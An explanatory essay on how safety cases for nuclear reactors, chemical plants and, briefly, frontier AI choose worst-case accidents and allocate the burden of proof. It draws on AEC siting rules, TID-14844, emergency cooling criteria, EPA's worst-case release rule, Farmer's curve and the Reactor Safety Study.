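# Choosing worst-case accidents and assigning the burden of proof in safety cases for high-hazard technologies

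## What is a safety case, and why must its accidents be chosen?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Companies that run nuclear reactors, chemical plants and offshore oil platforms write safety cases, and a regulator usually reads them before allowing work to begin. Since 2024, researchers and some developers have also adopted safety cases for advanced AI systems.

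Every safety case rests on a set of imagined accidents. An engineer can show that a plant survives a broken pipe, a loss of power or a flood of a certain height, but nobody can show that it is safe in general. Someone therefore has to choose which accidents to analyse and which to exclude as too far-fetched. If the choice is disputed, it matters a great deal who has to defend it. Regulators and courts have fought over these choices for decades, most fully in the licensing of nuclear reactors.

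### The basic terms

A hazard is a source of danger. Risk also includes how likely that danger is to cause harm. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) give the example of the ocean, which is a hazard to anyone who crosses it, but the risk is great for a person in a rowboat and small for a passenger on a liner. They write this as risk = hazard / safeguards. The equation can't be used for calculation, but it shows that adding safeguards reduces a risk without ever bringing it to zero.

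A scenario is a sequence of events leading from a first failure, act or outside event, called the initiating event, to a harm. The *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors in the United States, uses a parachute jump as an example. The jump is the initiating event, and three paths can follow: the main parachute opens and the jumper lands safely, the main fails but the reserve opens and the jumper lands safely, or both fail and the jumper dies.

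A configuration is the arrangement of material, equipment and conditions that an analysis assumes, such as how full the tank is, which pumps are running and which valve a crew has removed for repair. The same initiating event can be harmless in one configuration and fatal in another. For example, a failure of the main parachute is fatal if the jumper left the reserve at home.

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into four parts: objectives, such as keeping a certain risk below a certain level; arguments that the system meets them; evidence for the arguments; and a scope, meaning the conditions under which all this holds. Test results alone are not a safety case, because someone still has to explain why they are enough. In the United Kingdom, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) assesses nuclear safety cases. Its inspectors work from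 ONR's guide *Safety cases*, under which the case belongs to the duty holder, the company or person legally responsible for safety. The duty holder writes the case and is also supposed to be its main user.

The practice grew out of British nuclear licensing. In 1957 a fire broke out in one of the plutonium-producing reactors at Windscale. Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation* traces both the country's first nuclear installations act and its nuclear inspectorate to that fire. The *Nuclear Installations (Licensing and Insurance) Act 1959* allowed a minister to attach safety conditions to a site licence, covering accidents as well as normal running. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of the safety case to 1965, the year of the act under which ONR still licenses sites. Other industries followed, often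 after disasters of their own. Barrell (1992), who headed the British offshore safety regulator at the time, credited the 1974 explosion at the Flixborough chemical plant with reshaping the control of major hazards on land. He was then preparing safety case regulations for offshore installations after the destruction of the Piper Alpha platform. Carmakers, hospitals and the owners of high-rise buildings began using safety cases later. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly think safety cases improve safety, but that there is little empirical evidence either way. When ONR replaced two older guides in June 2026, it wrote in *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) that it wanted documents duty holders actually use, rather than ones they produce mainly to satisfy the regulatory process.

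### Risk as a list of scenarios

Kaplan and Garrick's main contribution was a definition of risk that starts from three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? An analyst answers by writing a table. Each row holds a scenario s, its probability p and its damage x, and the risk is the whole table:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

The NRC uses the same three questions, under the name "risk triplet", in the NRC's *Draft Terms for Inclusion in RIDM Desktop Glossary*.

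Kaplan and Garrick reject the common definition of risk as probability times consequence because it treats very different situations as equal. A plant with a one-in-a-hundred chance each year of killing one person and a plant with a one-in-a-million chance of killing ten thousand both score 0.01 deaths a year, yet hardly anyone would regulate them in the same way. Kaplan and Garrick instead keep the scenarios separate, sort them by damage, and add up the probabilities starting from the worst. This produces a curve showing the chance of suffering at least a given amount of damage. In a fuller version of the definition, they replace each probability with a spread of possible frequencies to show how unsure the analyst is.

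On this definition, an analysis can be no better than its list of scenarios. Suppose an analyst has found two scenarios for a chemical works: a small leak that injures one worker, with a chance of 1 in 100 a year, and a fire that kills ten people, with a chance of 1 in 10,000. The reported chance of ten or more deaths is then 1 in 10,000. But suppose the analyst missed a gas cloud that would kill a hundred people, with a chance of 1 in 2,000. The true chance of ten or more deaths is 6 in 10,000, six times the reported figure. Checking the arithmetic would not reveal the error, because both original entries are correct. Since probabilities are never negative, a missing scenario can only make the plant look safer than it is.

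### Why the list has to end

No complete list of possible accidents exists. A pipe can break at any point along its length, by any amount, at any moment, with the rest of the plant in any state. Kaplan and Garrick describe an objection that critics made to the Reactor Safety Study, a large American study of reactor accidents published in 1975. The critics argued that the true list is infinite and any analysis is finite, so the analysis is incomplete. They were worried about the accidents nobody had thought of.

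They reply that scenarios are really categories. "Pipe break" stands for a family of breaks, so a finite list can cover infinitely many events if the families are drawn sensibly. They also argue that incompleteness can't count against building reactors in particular, because an analysis of any alternative would also be incomplete. That doesn't seem to follow, since the accidents left out of the analysis could do more harm for some options than for others.

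Kaplan and Garrick add one more row to the table, a category called "other", which holds every scenario not listed elsewhere. This makes the list logically complete, and the analyst has to give "other" a probability like any other row. The evidence for that probability is that nothing in the category has happened yet, and they propose to weigh it with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new information.

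If surprises arrive at random at a steady rate, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−rate × T), so T clean years rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only rates above about 3/T. Ten thousand plant-years without a surprise are thus compatible with one every 3,300 plant-years or so. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 plant-years would take about 300,000 clean plant-years. The record for "other" is also clean by construction, because analysts move each surprise onto the list once it has happened. A fairer test would count how often real accidents followed a path that was missing from the list drawn up beforehand. Even with a good estimate for "other", an engineer could not decide how strong to make a wall without specifying the accident it must withstand.

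### Entering, dropping and justifying

So the list must stop somewhere, which requires separate decisions about which scenarios to include, which of those the analyst may then drop, and who must justify both choices. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft, separates these decisions quite clearly. ONR expects a systematic search for every initiating fault that could give someone a significant dose of radiation, including human errors and outside hazards. It then lets the duty holder leave certain faults out of the main design analysis, such as plant faults estimated to occur less than about once in 100,000 years. The duty holder must justify both choices and must still show by other means that the risk from the excluded faults is as low as reasonably practicable.

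With a threshold like this, it matters how faults are grouped. If an analyst divides a fault expected once in 10,000 years into twenty equally frequent variants, each has a frequency of 1 in 200,000 a year and falls below the threshold, though the plant is exactly as dangerous as before. In its draft, ONR tells duty holders not to subdivide similar faults to escape the requirements.

Accidents can also be chosen using verbal definitions instead of numbers. In *Risk Assessment*, Haugen and Rausand distinguish the worst-case scenario, which has the highest consequence physically possible, however unlikely, from the worst credible scenario, which has the highest consequence that someone could reasonably believe in. Nearly all the argument is about what counts as credible, because people have to decide that themselves, whereas physics determines what is possible.

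Deterministic and probabilistic analyses both need a list of accident scenarios, but they use it differently. A deterministic analysis tests whether the plant can withstand a particular accident, usually under harsh assumptions. ONR, for example, wants the analyst to assume the worst single failure in the safety equipment and the worst configuration of maintenance outages that the rules normally permit. This approach covers design basis accidents, which a facility must be designed to withstand within set limits. A probabilistic analysis, known as probabilistic risk assessment, adds up many scenarios, weighted by frequency, and tests whether the total risk stays below some level. The deterministic method gives a firm answer, but only about the chosen accidents. The probabilistic method covers more ground but depends on frequencies that may be little better than guesses. *The Role of Risk Modeling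 in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) found elements of both methods in all five industries it compared, including nuclear power, aviation and finance.

### Two tanks and an undecided question

A hypothetical plant keeps a toxic liquid in two tanks, surrounded by a concrete basin that can hold the contents of one. If both tanks fail, the liquid overflows towards a town. The operator estimates that each tank has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given year and treats the failures as independent, so it calculates a 1 in a million chance that both will fail in the same year. It drops the double failure as too unlikely.

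The regulator objects that both tanks stand on the same concrete slab. If the slab sinks, both could fail together, so the chance of a double failure might be nearer 1 in 10,000. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The American Nuclear Society's *The legacy of Windscale Pile No. 1* (2025) quotes the historian Thomas Wellock's account of the Reactor Safety Study, which found common-cause events among the major contributors to reactor risk. The two sides survey the slab and find that it has moved slightly, but the experts cannot agree whether it will move further.

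A tribunal now has to decide, and the evidence is inconclusive. With the same slab and the same survey, the outcome depends on which party has the burden of proof, the duty to persuade the decision-maker. That party loses if the evidence is insufficient. If the operator has the burden, it has failed to show that the tanks are independent, so the double failure stays in the analysis and the operator must enlarge the basin, move a tank or go without a licence. If the regulator has the burden, it has failed to show that the tanks can fail together, and the plant opens with the basin it has.

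The burden of production is the lesser duty to bring enough evidence for a point to be considered at all. Suppose the operator has the burden of proof, but anyone who raises a new accident must first produce some sign that it could happen. If a regulator merely asserts that the tanks might fail together, the operator needn't answer until the regulator produces the survey. The operator must then persuade the tribunal. Objectors could otherwise name accidents endlessly, but the rule can be hard for a regulator to meet, because the operator owns the slab and may hold the only measurements of it.

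The standard of proof is how convincing the evidence must be. If the tribunal thinks it 70 per cent likely that the tanks are independent, an operator will succeed if it must show only that independence is more likely than not, but fail if it must establish independence with 95 per cent confidence. An operator that knows it bears the burden of proof, but not which standard applies, therefore knows rather little about what it has to do.

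These rules matter more for rare catastrophes than for ordinary accidents. A factory can check its records to see how often its forklifts hit people, but nobody has hundreds of thousands of years of records for a pair of tanks. The evidence will therefore often be inconclusive, and the burden of proof will often decide the case. In Buhl and colleagues' account of the safety case, the system counts as unsafe until convincing arguments show otherwise, which puts the burden on whoever wants to run it. Whether the law also puts it there depends on the statute and the tribunal.

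## How can a rule fix the worst accident to analyse?

A regulator can end arguments about which accidents belong on the list by writing a severe one into a rule and making every applicant analyse it. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which licensed American reactors until 1975, did roughly this in 1962, when it was trying to settle how far from a city a company had to build a reactor.

### From distance to the maximum credible accident

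The commission's first method used distance alone. Mazuzan, in *Controlling the Atom*, a history written with J. Samuel Walker, describes a formula that a committee of safety advisers had worked out by 1948. The advisers imagined the worst accident they could: a reactor with no containment building releases half of its fission products, the radioactive fragments of split atoms, and the cloud drifts off the site. They assumed that a person at the boundary would receive 300 roentgens, an extremely severe dose. That gave

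exclusion radius in miles = 0.01 × √(power in kilowatts)

so a 10-megawatt reactor needed one mile of controlled land around it, and a station producing 1,000 megawatts of electricity needed about seventeen.

Seventeen miles was unworkable for electricity companies, which wanted to build near their customers because transmission lines are expensive. Engineers proposed enclosing the reactor in a gas-tight shell, called a containment, so that it could be built closer. General Electric's designers put one around a reactor at West Milton, New York, and nearly every later American power reactor had one. But nobody had worked out how much distance a containment could replace, so the commission judged each site separately. At Elk River, Minnesota, in 1958, the applicant calculated that a person standing at the boundary for eight hours after a meltdown would receive 4,800 rem (a unit of radiation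 dose weighted for biological harm) to the thyroid gland. The commission's staff and advisers agreed that this was much too high to accept as a standard, but they recommended approval, subject to conditions on the containment and the surrounding land.

Decisions like this one made people want a rule, which had to specify the accident to analyse. Mazuzan explains that if regulators assumed the worst accident conceivable, only sites hundreds of miles from people would be acceptable, whereas any site would be if they assumed that enough safety equipment worked. They chose an accident between these extremes and called it the maximum credible accident. It was the most hazardous release that a single equipment failure or operating error could cause, and no other believable accident could be worse. For a water-cooled reactor they took this to be the complete rupture of a large pipe, though they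 were never entirely sure that they had thought of every accident. After the rupture, the cooling water flashes to steam and escapes, the fuel melts, and some of the fission products get into the containment, which stays intact.

### What did "credible" mean?

The Atomic Energy Commission published proposed site criteria in 1959, withdrew them after the industry protested, and tried again in February 1961. *Comments on Site Criteria* (1961) collects the replies to the second attempt. A research project at the University of Michigan Law School could not see how anyone would identify a "maximum believable accident" precisely enough for a rule. The Michigan lawyers wanted each applicant to set out the types of accident credible for its own reactor, and they didn't want the safety decision to rest solely on the worst of them.

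The draft made matters worse by also aiming to avoid a "catastrophic" number of deaths even in an accident "not normally considered credible". Atomics International, a reactor manufacturer, complained that both phrases could be interpreted subjectively in many ways. Staff at Oak Ridge National Laboratory objected that a designer could hardly work to an objective for an incredible accident that nobody had specified. Philip Sporn of American Electric Power also called this part of the draft unworkable, but he defended the use of judgement. He saw no alternative to having experts decide which was the worst accident plausible enough to consider, and basing the safety decision on that.

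A few months earlier, the commission's own advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, had raised a different worry in *Reactor Site Criteria* (1960), a letter to the commission's chairman. They called their standard accident "an arbitrary artifact" and warned that fixed numbers would give "a false sense of positiveness". They also feared that a company that had met official numbers would stop watching for problems with its site. Clifford Beck, who led the drafting for the commission's staff, expected instead that companies would work harder to "beat the system" by proving that their reactors deserved better numbers.

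Mazuzan recounts that the staff deleted the disputed phrase "maximum credible accident" from the 1961 draft but kept the assumed release of fission products, which served the same purpose. The commission approved the final rule, 10 CFR Part 100, in March 1962. It moved the sample calculation into a separate paper, *Calculation of Distance Factors for Power and Test Reactor Sites* (DiNunno, Anderson and colleagues, 1962), usually called TID-14844. That paper defines the maximum credible accident as one whose hazard no other accident "considered credible" would exceed, so the definition relies on the word that the critics had questioned. The critics seem to have been right about the word, but it mattered less than they feared for an applicant with a water-cooled reactor, because TID-14844 specified what percentages of the fission products to assume were released.

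### The calculation in TID-14844

DiNunno and colleagues begin with the source term, which is the assumed amount, kind and timing of a release of hazardous material. They then trace the material from the building to a person's lungs. At most steps they choose a pessimistic value and estimate how much it overstates the dose.

| Step | Assumption | Estimated overstatement of the dose |
|---|---|---|
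| Release from the fuel | 100% of the noble gases, 50% of the halogens (which include iodine), 1% of the solids | Not given as a factor |
| Plate-out | Half of the released iodine sticks to surfaces inside the building | Natural removal could cut the dose by 3 to 10 times, not just 2; sprays and filters by a further 10 to 1,000 |
| Containment leak | 0.1% of the airborne material a day, at a constant rate | 5 to 10 times |
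| Wind direction | No shift while the leak lasts | 2 to 50 times if the leak lasts for days |
| Weather | A temperature inversion, with wind at 1 metre a second | 5 to 1,000 times in the weather found about three-quarters of the time |

Iodine matters most because the thyroid gland concentrates it. The fraction of the core's iodine that gets outside in the first two hours is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.001 × (2/24) ≈ 0.00002

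or about 0.002 per cent. A reactor that has run for a long time holds about 25,100 curies of iodine-131 for each megawatt of heat it produces (the curie measures radioactivity), so roughly 0.52 curies per megawatt escape in two hours.

To turn this into a dose, DiNunno and colleagues use a standard formula for a spreading cloud:

amount inhaled = (Q × P × R) / (π × u × σy × σz)

Q is the release per megawatt, P the reactor's power, R the breathing rate, u the wind speed, and σy and σz the sideways and vertical spread of the cloud at the chosen distance. In the example of the Dresden reactor near Chicago, which produced 630 megawatts of heat, about 330 curies of iodine-131 leak out. Half a mile downwind, the cloud's spread is about 43 metres sideways and 7.5 metres vertically. A person there breathing at a working rate would inhale about 0.0001 curies, which gives the thyroid roughly 170 rem.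 The other forms of iodine bring the total to about 300 rem.

That is almost exactly the limit. Part 100 required an exclusion area large enough that a person at its edge for the first two hours would receive no more than 25 rem to the whole body or 300 rem to the thyroid. The outer edge of the surrounding "low population zone" had to meet the same limits for the entire passage of the cloud. This was much harder to meet, because about 140 times as much iodine-131 escapes over the whole accident as in the first two hours. The nearest town of more than about 25,000 people had to be at least one and a third times as far from the reactor as the outer edge of that zone.

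Mazuzan gives half a mile as both the calculated and the actual exclusion distance at Dresden, where the 1948 formula would have required nearly eight miles. DiNunno and colleagues wanted a method whose results agreed with the sites that the commission was already approving, so this match is not independent evidence that the earlier judgements were safe. Their calculation did make those judgements consistent and visible.

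The 25 rem whole-body dose limit had better support than the 300 rem thyroid limit. It came from advice on the once-in-a-lifetime emergency dose for radiation workers, and no similar advice existed for 300 rem to the thyroid. An Oak Ridge scientist argued at the time for 150 rem, because the standard-setting bodies allowed the thyroid six times the whole-body dose. Parillo (2019), in *10 CFR 2.802 Petition for rulemaking Accident Dose Criteria*, calls the 300 rem limit "somewhat arbitrary". DiNunno and colleagues insisted that neither limit was an acceptable dose for the public. They meant the limits as reference values for comparing sites, given that serious accidents were very unlikely.

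All of this assumes that the containment holds. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards acknowledged that its own version of the calculation "tacitly assumed" this. It explained that it was "more confident, but not certain" that a failing pipe or vessel would tear rather than shatter into fragments that could pierce the containment. If the containment failed completely at the start, DiNunno and colleagues wrote, the consequences would grow by "many orders of magnitude". In their calculation, a quarter of the core's iodine is airborne inside the containment, but only 0.002 per cent of the core's total leaks out in two hours. Without the containment, up to 12,000 times as much could escape.

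### The core-melt debate and emergency cooling

By 1966 companies were applying to build reactors about four times as powerful as Dresden. Fuel keeps producing heat from radioactive decay after a reactor shuts down, and with cores that large the commission's advisers could no longer be confident that melted fuel would stay inside the containment. The fuel might melt through the floor, or the pressure might burst the shell. TID-14844 had combined a meltdown with an intact containment, which was no longer the worst believable accident if a meltdown could itself destroy the containment.

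The change is visible in the licensing of Indian Point 2, a large reactor about 24 miles from New York City. The safety advisers wanted more flow from the two systems that would flood the core with water after a pipe rupture. They also wanted to review the final design before the builder committed to it. In its 1966 decision, the licensing board said these requests reflected a concern "not heretofore expressed" in the advisers' reports. Elizabeth Hogan, who had testified to Congress on reactor safety, quoted the decision in a letter that the executive director of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy forwarded to the commission (Conway, 1967).

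The commission set up a task force under the physicist William Ergen. In 1967 the task force reported that it could not assure the commission that a containment would survive the melting of a large core, and it recommended better emergency cooling. From then on, safety was supposed to depend mainly on keeping the fuel from melting.

The commission nevertheless kept the 1962 release for judging sites. An applicant therefore analysed the same broken pipe in two incompatible ways. For siting, the applicant assumed that the fuel melted but the containment held, and for cooling, that the emergency pumps worked and the fuel stayed largely in place. Neither calculation covered a meltdown that breached the containment. The commission grouped such meltdowns with its "Class 9" accidents and left them outside the design basis.

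### The broken pipe and the single failure

In 1971 the Atomic Energy Commission set out its design requirements in *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*. The document defines a loss-of-coolant accident to include pipe breaks up to "the double-ended rupture of the largest pipe" in the cooling system, in which the pipe breaks completely and water flows out of both ends. This is a neat way to fix an initiating event, because no pipe break can be bigger and nobody has to estimate how often such a rupture happens.

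The "largest pipe" limit rests partly on a judgement about which accidents are credible. The steel vessel that holds the core could in principle split and make a larger hole, but regulators left that out because they thought careful design and inspection made it too unlikely. Later decisions also let some operators exclude certain pipe breaks.

The commission also had to specify what else goes wrong after the pipe breaks. Its single-failure criterion requires the safety systems to still do their job if any one component fails. Several failures with one cause count as a single failure. Suppose two emergency pumps each have their own generator. If one generator fails, its pump stops, and the other pump has to be enough. If both pumps share a generator, the design does not meet the criterion, because one failure stops both.

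The Atomic Energy Commission had not yet decided when a designer must assume the failure of a passive part, such as a pipe, in a system that carries fluid. It also had not developed specific requirements for duplicate parts that fail together for a systematic reason. Hogan had already enclosed evidence that this mattered, in pages from a 1964 textbook in which T. J. Thompson and J. G. Beckerley reviewed past reactor accidents. They told engineers to beware of the label "independent", and found at least three basic causes in almost every accident: a hidden design flaw, a human error and a problem with the instruments.

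A defender can answer that the criterion is a test that forces designers to include spare equipment, not a prediction of how accidents happen. It works well against random breakdowns but much less well against something like the sinking slab under the two tanks, unless somebody has already noticed that the tanks share it.

It was also uncertain whether the emergency cooling water would reach the core. In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, escaping steam carried most of it out through the break. The commission issued interim cooling requirements in June 1971 and held public hearings on them from January 1972 into 1973, producing more than 20,000 pages of transcript. The Union of Concerned Scientists and allied groups cross-examined experts from the industry and the commission, and some researchers from the commission's own laboratories testified that they doubted the computer models.

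The resulting rule, 10 CFR 50.46, took its final form around the turn of 1974. Its limits concern the cladding, the thin zirconium-alloy tubes around the fuel, because very hot zirconium reacts with steam, gives off heat and hydrogen, and turns brittle. After the pipe break, an applicant's calculation must show that:

- the cladding gets no hotter than 2,200°F (about 1,204°C);
- steam oxidises no more than 17 per cent of the cladding's thickness at any point;
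- the reaction produces no more than 1 per cent of the hydrogen that would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted;
- the core keeps a shape that water can still cool;
- cooling can continue for as long as the fuel needs it.

Applicants must also analyse breaks of enough sizes and in enough places to find the most severe one. The double-ended break is the largest they must consider, but it isn't necessarily the worst for the fuel.

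### The largest vessel, emptied in ten minutes

In 1996 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set a blunter worst-case rule for chemical plants. The rule, 40 CFR 68.25, applies to sites that hold more than set quantities of listed toxic or flammable substances. For a toxic gas, the owner assumes that the greatest amount held in any single vessel or pipe escapes in ten minutes. Unless local records justify less pessimistic conditions, the owner also assumes a wind of 1.5 metres a second and very stable air, which make the cloud thin out slowly. The owner then calculates how far the gas travels before its concentration falls below a listed level.

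The owner does not have to give a cause or a probability for the release. The owner may count only passive safeguards, meaning those that work without people, machinery or an energy supply, and only if they would survive the event that caused the release. A wall or an enclosure may qualify, but a pumped spray, an alarm or an automatic shut-off valve does not.

Consider a waterworks with several one-ton cylinders of chlorine, each holding 2,000 pounds, or about 907 kilograms. The worst case is one full cylinder:

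907 kg ÷ 10 minutes ≈ 91 kg a minute

The listed concentration for chlorine is 0.0087 milligrams per litre. Diluting 907 kilograms to that level takes about 100 million cubic metres of air, a cube roughly 470 metres on each side. In the assumed wind, the cloud is 900 metres long by the time the cylinder is empty. If the cylinder stands in a building that would survive the accident and halve the rate at which gas escapes, the owner may assume a release of about 45 kilograms a minute. The owner may not assume a lower rate if the building also has an electric scrubber, even one that would remove nearly all the chlorine.

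The rule requires the owner to analyse a smaller quantity instead of the largest vessel if its higher temperature or pressure, or its position nearer the site boundary, would send the harmful concentration further off the site. Many owners must also describe a more likely accident, and in that analysis they may count active equipment such as the scrubber.

### How well does a fixed case work?

A fixed case is easy to check. Anyone with Dresden's power rating and the published assumptions can recalculate its exclusion distance, as above, without knowing much else about the plant. A fixed case is also hard to bargain over, because a company can't get a smaller accident by arguing that large pipes almost never break or that its chlorine cylinders are new.

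In the nuclear case, the bargaining shifted to safety equipment. Part 100 gives a calculated exclusion distance of 0.48 miles for the first Indian Point reactor, but the actual distance was 0.3 miles, and the regulators accepted a double containment as compensation. According to Parillo, by the late 1970s some people inside the Nuclear Regulatory Commission worried that enough safety equipment could make almost any site acceptable on paper. A task force recommended fixed distances instead, but after many objections the commission kept the dose calculation.

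The EPA prevented most of this by refusing to count active equipment. As a result, a waterworks with an excellent scrubber reports the same worst-case distance as one with no scrubber. An owner can also cut the reported release to a tenth by dividing a large tank into ten small ones, even though the amount of chlorine on the site stays the same. That might improve safety if the tanks are well separated, but the reported release is just as low if they stand side by side.

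A fixed case can also direct design effort towards one accident. In 1961 the Oak Ridge staff warned the Atomic Energy Commission that rigid criteria could remove the incentive to develop inherently safer reactors and other kinds of containment. They also wanted stricter dose limits for accidents in waste stores and fuel-handling areas outside the containment, which would release less radioactive material but be much more likely. Parillo, an engineer at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission who petitioned as an individual, makes a related complaint about the present rules. They allow a calculated dose of 25 rem in two hours for a member of the public, but only 5 rem over thirty days for operators in the control room. He argues that plants' safety systems may therefore be designed more to protect the operators than the public.

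Defenders of the method reply that a severe enough case also covers accidents nobody has listed. Engineers call this a bounding case, one whose consequences are at least as bad as those of every case it stands for. Suppose fuel melts by some route that no analyst imagined. If it releases no more than TID-14844 assumes, and the containment leaks no faster, people at the boundary are no worse off than the calculation shows. This partly solves the problem of missing scenarios, because the analyst needs an upper limit on the harm rather than a complete list of causes. Even the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum, which disliked the 1961 proposal, told the commission that assuming an accident near the theoretical upper limit was the only way to make one numerical standard fit every reactor.

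The reply works only if the assumed release is an upper limit. DiNunno and colleagues admitted that the total release into the containment could in theory be six times what they assumed, and the release of long-lived material up to 99 times. The reply also works only if the unlisted accident leaves the credited safeguards intact, which the 1966 debate put in doubt.

Accidents can also differ in kind and not just in size, so showing that a plant survives a large pipe break doesn't show that it would survive a small one. A large break empties the cooling system quickly, so the pressure drops and low-pressure pumps can refill the system. A small break can leave the pressure too high for those pumps, and it develops over hours, during which operators can misread their instruments, as they did at Three Mile Island in 1979.

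The EPA's case has similar limits. It covers almost any leak from a single vessel, though a vessel that splits open can empty in less than the ten minutes the rule assumes. It does not cover two vessels that fail together, so the owner of the two tanks on the sinking slab would have to report the contents of only one.

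## How are accidents chosen by how often they might happen?

An analyst can estimate how often each accident would happen and use the estimate to decide how thoroughly the plant must be protected against it. Unlike choosing a fixed worst case, this method takes account of how likely each accident is. Nuclear regulators have moved slowly toward it since the late 1960s, and aircraft regulators use a version of it.

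### Farmer's curve

In 1959 Clifford Beck of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) admitted that it was "inherently impossible to give an objective definition" of a credible accident. The remark appears in the NRC's *Technology-Inclusive Identification of Licensing Events for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), a guide for companies applying to build reactors. F. R. Farmer, who worked on reactor safety at the UK Atomic Energy Authority, proposed in 1967 to stop trying to define one. Likelihood is continuous, and there is no particular point at which accidents stop being credible. If regulators draw a line, two almost identical accidents can fall on opposite sides of it, so that the designer must defend fully against one but may ignore the other.

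Farmer wanted to plot every accident on a graph, with the amount of radioactive iodine released along one axis and the estimated frequency along the other. He then drew a limit that sloped downwards, so that larger releases had to be rarer. On logarithmic scales the main part of his line had a slope of −1.5, which means

permitted frequency ∝ release^(−1.5)

A release ten times as large therefore had to be about 32 times as rare. If the line allows a release of 1,000 curies once in 1,000 years, it allows 10,000 curies only about once in 32,000 years. A slope of −1 would allow the larger release once in 10,000 years, and both accidents would contribute the same average release per year. Farmer deliberately made his line steeper to limit large accidents more strictly.

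The proposal shifted the dispute from which adjective fits an accident to how often it might happen. This is an improvement because evidence can count for or against a frequency estimate. But someone has to estimate the frequency of accidents that have never happened. Each accident is also compared with the line on the graph separately, so a plant could pass with a hundred possible accidents, each just below the line.

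### How an event tree works

Engineers estimate the frequency of an unprecedented accident by breaking it into steps that have happened before. An event tree starts with an initiating event and splits at each safety system into a branch for success and a branch for failure. The analyst multiplies the probabilities along each path. If nobody has data on the failure of a whole system, the analyst draws a fault tree, which works backwards from that failure to the pumps, valves and human errors that could cause it.

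Suppose a cooling pipe breaks once in 10,000 years, emergency cooling fails 1 time in 100 after such a break, and the containment fails 1 time in 10 after the cooling has failed.

| Emergency cooling | Containment | Calculation | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Not needed | 0.0001 × 0.99 | About 1 in 10,000 a year |
| Fails | Holds | 0.0001 × 0.01 × 0.9 | About 1 in 1.1 million a year |
| Fails | Fails | 0.0001 × 0.01 × 0.1 | 1 in 10 million a year |

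The last row is the accident that harms the public. Its tiny frequency is the product of three ordinary numbers. The figure of 1 in 10 for the containment is right only if nothing that stops the cooling also weakens the containment.

Now suppose that half of the cooling failures happen because one electrical switchboard fails, and the same switchboard powers the equipment that keeps the containment from overheating. When the switchboard fails, both systems fail. For the other half of the cooling failures, the containment still fails 1 time in 10. The frequency of the worst accident becomes

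0.0001 × (0.005 + 0.005 × 0.1) = 0.00000055

or about 1 in 1.8 million a year, five and a half times the first answer. The pipe breaks no more often than before and the cooling is no less reliable. If the switchboard caused only a tenth of the cooling failures, the answer would be about 1 in 5.3 million. If it caused all of them, the answer would be 1 in a million, and the containment would give no protection against this accident at all.

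### What the Reactor Safety Study did

The first full attempt to do this for power reactors was the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), often called WASH-1400 after its report number. The AEC began the work in 1972 under Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It took three years, about 60 people and roughly $4 million. The team analysed the Surry 1 and Peach Bottom 2 plants in detail and treated them as typical of the 100 reactors it expected to be running by about 1980.

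The team used event trees to define thousands of possible accident paths and fault trees to estimate how often the safety systems would fail. It then combined the releases with weather records and census data, which gave 140,000 combinations of release, weather and exposed population. The main results were:

| Accident | Estimated frequency for one plant |
|---|---|
| The core melts | 1 in 20,000 a year |
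| At least 10 people die soon afterwards | 1 in 3 million a year |
| At least 100 people die soon afterwards | 1 in 10 million a year |
| At least 1,000 people die soon afterwards | 1 in 100 million a year |
| 3,300 people die soon afterwards, the largest number calculated | About 1 in a billion a year |

With 100 plants running, the first row implies about one meltdown nationwide every 200 years. The team expected that a typical meltdown would kill nobody in the short term, because the containment and other features would trap most of the radioactive material. The table's death counts exclude later cancers, which the team estimated separately.

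At the time, American reactors of this type had run for about 200 reactor-years without a meltdown. By the rule of thumb for clean records, that excludes, with 95 per cent confidence, only frequencies above about 1 in 67 per reactor-year. The record was too short to confirm the figure of 1 in 20,000, so readers had to rely on the analysis in the trees.

The trees showed that the large pipe break and the sudden rupture of the reactor vessel were not the dominant causes of risk, as regulatory staff at the AEC (1974) noticed when they reviewed the draft. This was a useful surprise, because the commission had just spent two years on hearings about emergency cooling after a large pipe break. But the study team still partly focused on large breaks. In the draft, it calculated releases only for accidents that began with one and fitted all the others into the resulting categories, although the others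 made up most of the probability.

### What the reviewers criticised

The AEC staff called the study a breakthrough and agreed that the risk was very low. They even thought the team had substantially overestimated how often cores would melt. But they cautioned that the calculated result was "only as good as human imagination has permitted" and that the factors the team multiplied together might not be independent.

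Earthquakes illustrate both points, because a strong enough earthquake can break the pipe, stop the pumps and crack the containment. In the draft, the team estimated the chance of an earthquake stronger than the plant's design earthquake at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million a year, and the chance that the design earthquake would disable enough equipment to melt the core at between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100. On that basis, the team left earthquakes out of its total. Yet the upper ends of the two ranges multiply to 1 in 100,000 a year, a fifth of the study's total for meltdowns, and a stronger earthquake would presumably do more damage than the design earthquake. The AEC staff found the treatment too shallow to justify the conclusion. They also wanted the team to allow for design and manufacturing errors, which can put the same flaw into every copy of a part.

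They also criticized the team's use of medians. The team described its uncertainty about each frequency with a lognormal distribution, which is skewed because the true value might be far above the best guess but not below zero. The mean of such a distribution is higher than the median, the value that is as likely to be too high as too low. The staff estimated that using medians made the accident probabilities about half what they should have been. The gap between the mean and the median grows with the uncertainty. The mean is about 1.6 times the median if the 95th percentile is five times the median, and about 2.7 times the median if it is ten times.

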